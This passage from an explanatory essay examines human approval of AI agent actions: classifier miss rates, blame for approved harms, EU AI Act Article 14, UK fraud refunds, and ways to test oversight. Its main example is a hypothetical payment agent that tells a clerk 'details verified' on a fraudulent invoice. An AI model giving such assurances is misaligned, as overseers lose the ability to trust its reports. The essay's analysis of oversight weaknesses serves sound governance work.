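where m is the share of harmful actions that the automated reviewer misses, d is the share of those that the person catches, and the other terms are as before. In Anthropic's experiment, m was 11% and d was 5.2%, so a 30-second glance costing $0.50 pays for itself only if the expected harm (p × L) exceeds about $88. If an expert takes five minutes, at a cost of $5, and catches half of what the classifier missed, the threshold is about $91. But once the expected harm reaches $1,000, the glance prevents less than $6 of it and the careful review about $55.

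People have to arrange such reviews in advance, for example with an ask rule for every deployment, because a harmful action that the classifier wrongly allows never produces a prompt.

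## Who is responsible for a harmful action that a person approved?

Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve every payment that its AI agent proposes. The agent receives a £20,000 invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier, but a fraudster has changed the account number. The approval screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the agent's note "details verified". The clerk clicks "Approve" and the fraudster gets the money.

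Companies use sign-offs to prevent harm, to record that someone with authority permitted an action, and to decide whom to blame if it goes wrong. The clerk's sign-off did not prevent harm, but it served the other two purposes well. The bank can show that it followed a valid instruction, and the managers can name the clerk in the incident report. The signatures in the Bybit theft were valid in the same way.

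The log's contents can change who looks responsible. If it stores only the clerk's name and the time, investigators will see an employee who approved a fraudulent payment. Storing what was on the screen as well will let them see that the account number was missing.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight mainly in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this job must be able to:

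- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the situation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

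The guide *Human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) also makes the organization using the system responsible for giving overseers competence, training, authority and support. A company therefore can't meet its obligations under the Act just by appointing someone to click "Approve".

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Machinery will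 get equivalent requirements under its own regulation. A provider that puts a model of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design.

An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but the clerk's payment agent and most coding and email agents probably wouldn't be.

Even for the systems it covers, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognizes automation bias. Awareness of the bias alone isn't enough to prevent it, as Skitka's trained participants showed in the flight simulator.

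### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the people closest to an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters where the accident began.

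In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognize her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Soon afterward, the local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish also discusses Tesla's 2015 proposal that its cars would change lanes by themselves only after the driver clicked the turn signal. The click would serve as a sign-off, making the maneuver the driver's decision even though the car chose it.

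Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often it applies. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could at least see that something was wrong. An approval prompt leaves a person more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because someone reading the log would think the person had a chance to stop the action.

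Her article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. She accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to the meltdown, but she objects to investigations that stop at those mistakes.

### How oversight can excuse a flawed system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving false assurance that a faulty system is safe to use.

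In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants' risk, as long as the judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it can, the judges' discretion is a safeguard only if they correct the score's errors, and studies suggest that people often override such scores in harmful ways.

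Green also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified a man. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective because they had chosen to introduce the system.

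Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An overseer can't check such a prediction when it is made, but if the screen had shown the account number, the clerk could have compared it with the supplier's file. People may therefore oversee some agent actions better than his evidence suggests.

His second argument applies more directly to agents. A company could give an agent access to all its bank accounts and defend the decision by pointing to the approval button. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that agent products tell users to double-check the work but give them almost none of the tools to do so.

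### The case for a named approver

Even an unreliable approver can prevent some losses. If fraudsters attempted 100 payments of £20,000 and clerks refused 13.6% of them, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's experiment refused dangerous commands, the clerks would save about £272,000 of the £2 million. That saving is worthwhile unless the company relied on the clerks instead of a check that would have stopped more.

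A named approver can also explain what happened, which helps investigators find out how the screen was misleading. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society. People may take more care if they expect someone to examine their decisions.

The case for blaming the approver is convincing when they had the relevant facts, enough time and a real option to refuse. For example, a clerk who approved a payment despite a visible mismatch in the account number would deserve some blame, but would deserve little if the screen omitted the number. The company can also name the people who designed the screen and set the agent's payment limits, so that the clerk isn't the only person accountable for the loss.

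### Refunds for people who approved a fraudulent payment

Under UK payment law, the person who approves a payment does not always bear the loss. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Banks that carry out these payments are following their customers' instructions, but since 7 October 2024 they have had to reimburse many victims.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set out most of the terms in the PSR's *APP scams policy statement* (2023) and summarized them in slides (PSR (2024)). It later cut the maximum refund from £415,000 to £85,000, which still covers over 99% of claims, according to Finextra's *PSR confirms £85k reimbursement limit for APP fraud victims*. For Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, the main terms are:

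| | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Amount the bank may deduct | Up to £100, but nothing from vulnerable customers |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Time to claim | 13 months from the last payment |
| Time to refund | Five business days, which the bank can pause in some circumstances |
| Exceptions | Fraud by the customer, or gross negligence (unless the customer is vulnerable) |
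| Not covered | Civil disputes and payments for unlawful purposes |

A person tricked into sending £20,000 would therefore get back at least £19,900, with each bank paying £9,950.

Gross negligence requires much more than a careless click. FINTRAIL's *Details of new UK requirements* quotes the regulator calling it a "very high bar". The bank has to consider whether the customer took account of warnings, reported the fraud promptly, answered requests for information and agreed to involve the police.

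An independent review found that the policy has worked fairly well. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), fraud losses have fallen by £73 million a year, and victims now recover 65% of their losses overall, up from 54%. For claims within the rules, the figure is 97%. (The regulator's dashboard puts it at 88%, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), perhaps because the dashboard's total includes amounts below the £100 deduction and above the £85,000 limit.)

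The review found no significant sign that customers had become careless because they expected a refund. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that it also found banks had a stronger incentive to prevent fraud. Some victims still get nothing because their losses fall outside the rules, and the regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026.

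These rules would not cover many losses caused by agents. They protect consumers, so the clerk's employer couldn't claim if it were a large company. They also apply only to fraud, so they wouldn't help someone whose agent chose the wrong account. And a refund can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file. But a similar principle could make the companies that design or deploy agents bear more of the losses when an approval process misleads people.

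### Oversight beyond "yes" or "no"

Researchers and companies increasingly describe approval as one of several forms of oversight. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies. Its companion report on agents states that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex tasks. It recommends asking for human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can also monitor an agent as it works, review actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help.

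Some products already go beyond a choice between approving and rejecting an action. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before some actions, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses certain high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add missing information. With such an option, the clerk could have entered the account number from the supplier's file.

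The companion report also calls for controls that the agent can't tamper with and that let people pause, redirect, stop and reverse its work. It divides responsibility for oversight. Developers should build the controls, organizations using agents should decide when people must step in, and whoever coordinates several agents should maintain oversight across all of them.

Under the principle of "graduated autonomy", an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This would reduce the burden on reviewers, but a good record can lead people to trust an agent too much, as happened with Summer Yue's agent.

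The companion report describes emerging practices but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage.

### What evidence would an organization need?

Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Developers would first run experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish its case for public review and keep monitoring how people used the algorithm afterward. A company could test an agent's approval process in much the same way, but it would need different evidence for each purpose of a sign-off:

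| Claim about the approvals | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| They prevent harm | Catch rates and wrongful refusal rates from realistic planted requests, and the share of risky actions that reach a person | A training certificate, a stop button or a high approval rate |
| They record authority | A record of the exact action, what the screen showed, and proof that the same action ran | A name and a time |
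| They assign blame fairly | Proof that approvers had the necessary facts, enough time and freedom to refuse | A policy that makes the approver responsible |

The company should also measure what people add to its other safeguards. Suppose it plants 200 payments with altered account numbers. Automated checks block 150, and clerks refuse 20 of the other 50. The company could truthfully report that it stopped 85% of the payments, but the clerks caught only 40% of those that reached them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 54%.

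The company would need to repeat the test after a major change to the agent, the screen or the clerks' workload. If the clerks caught almost nothing, their approvals could still serve as a record of who authorized each payment, but the company would need another way to prevent fraud, such as a rule that blocks payments to any account not already on the supplier's file.
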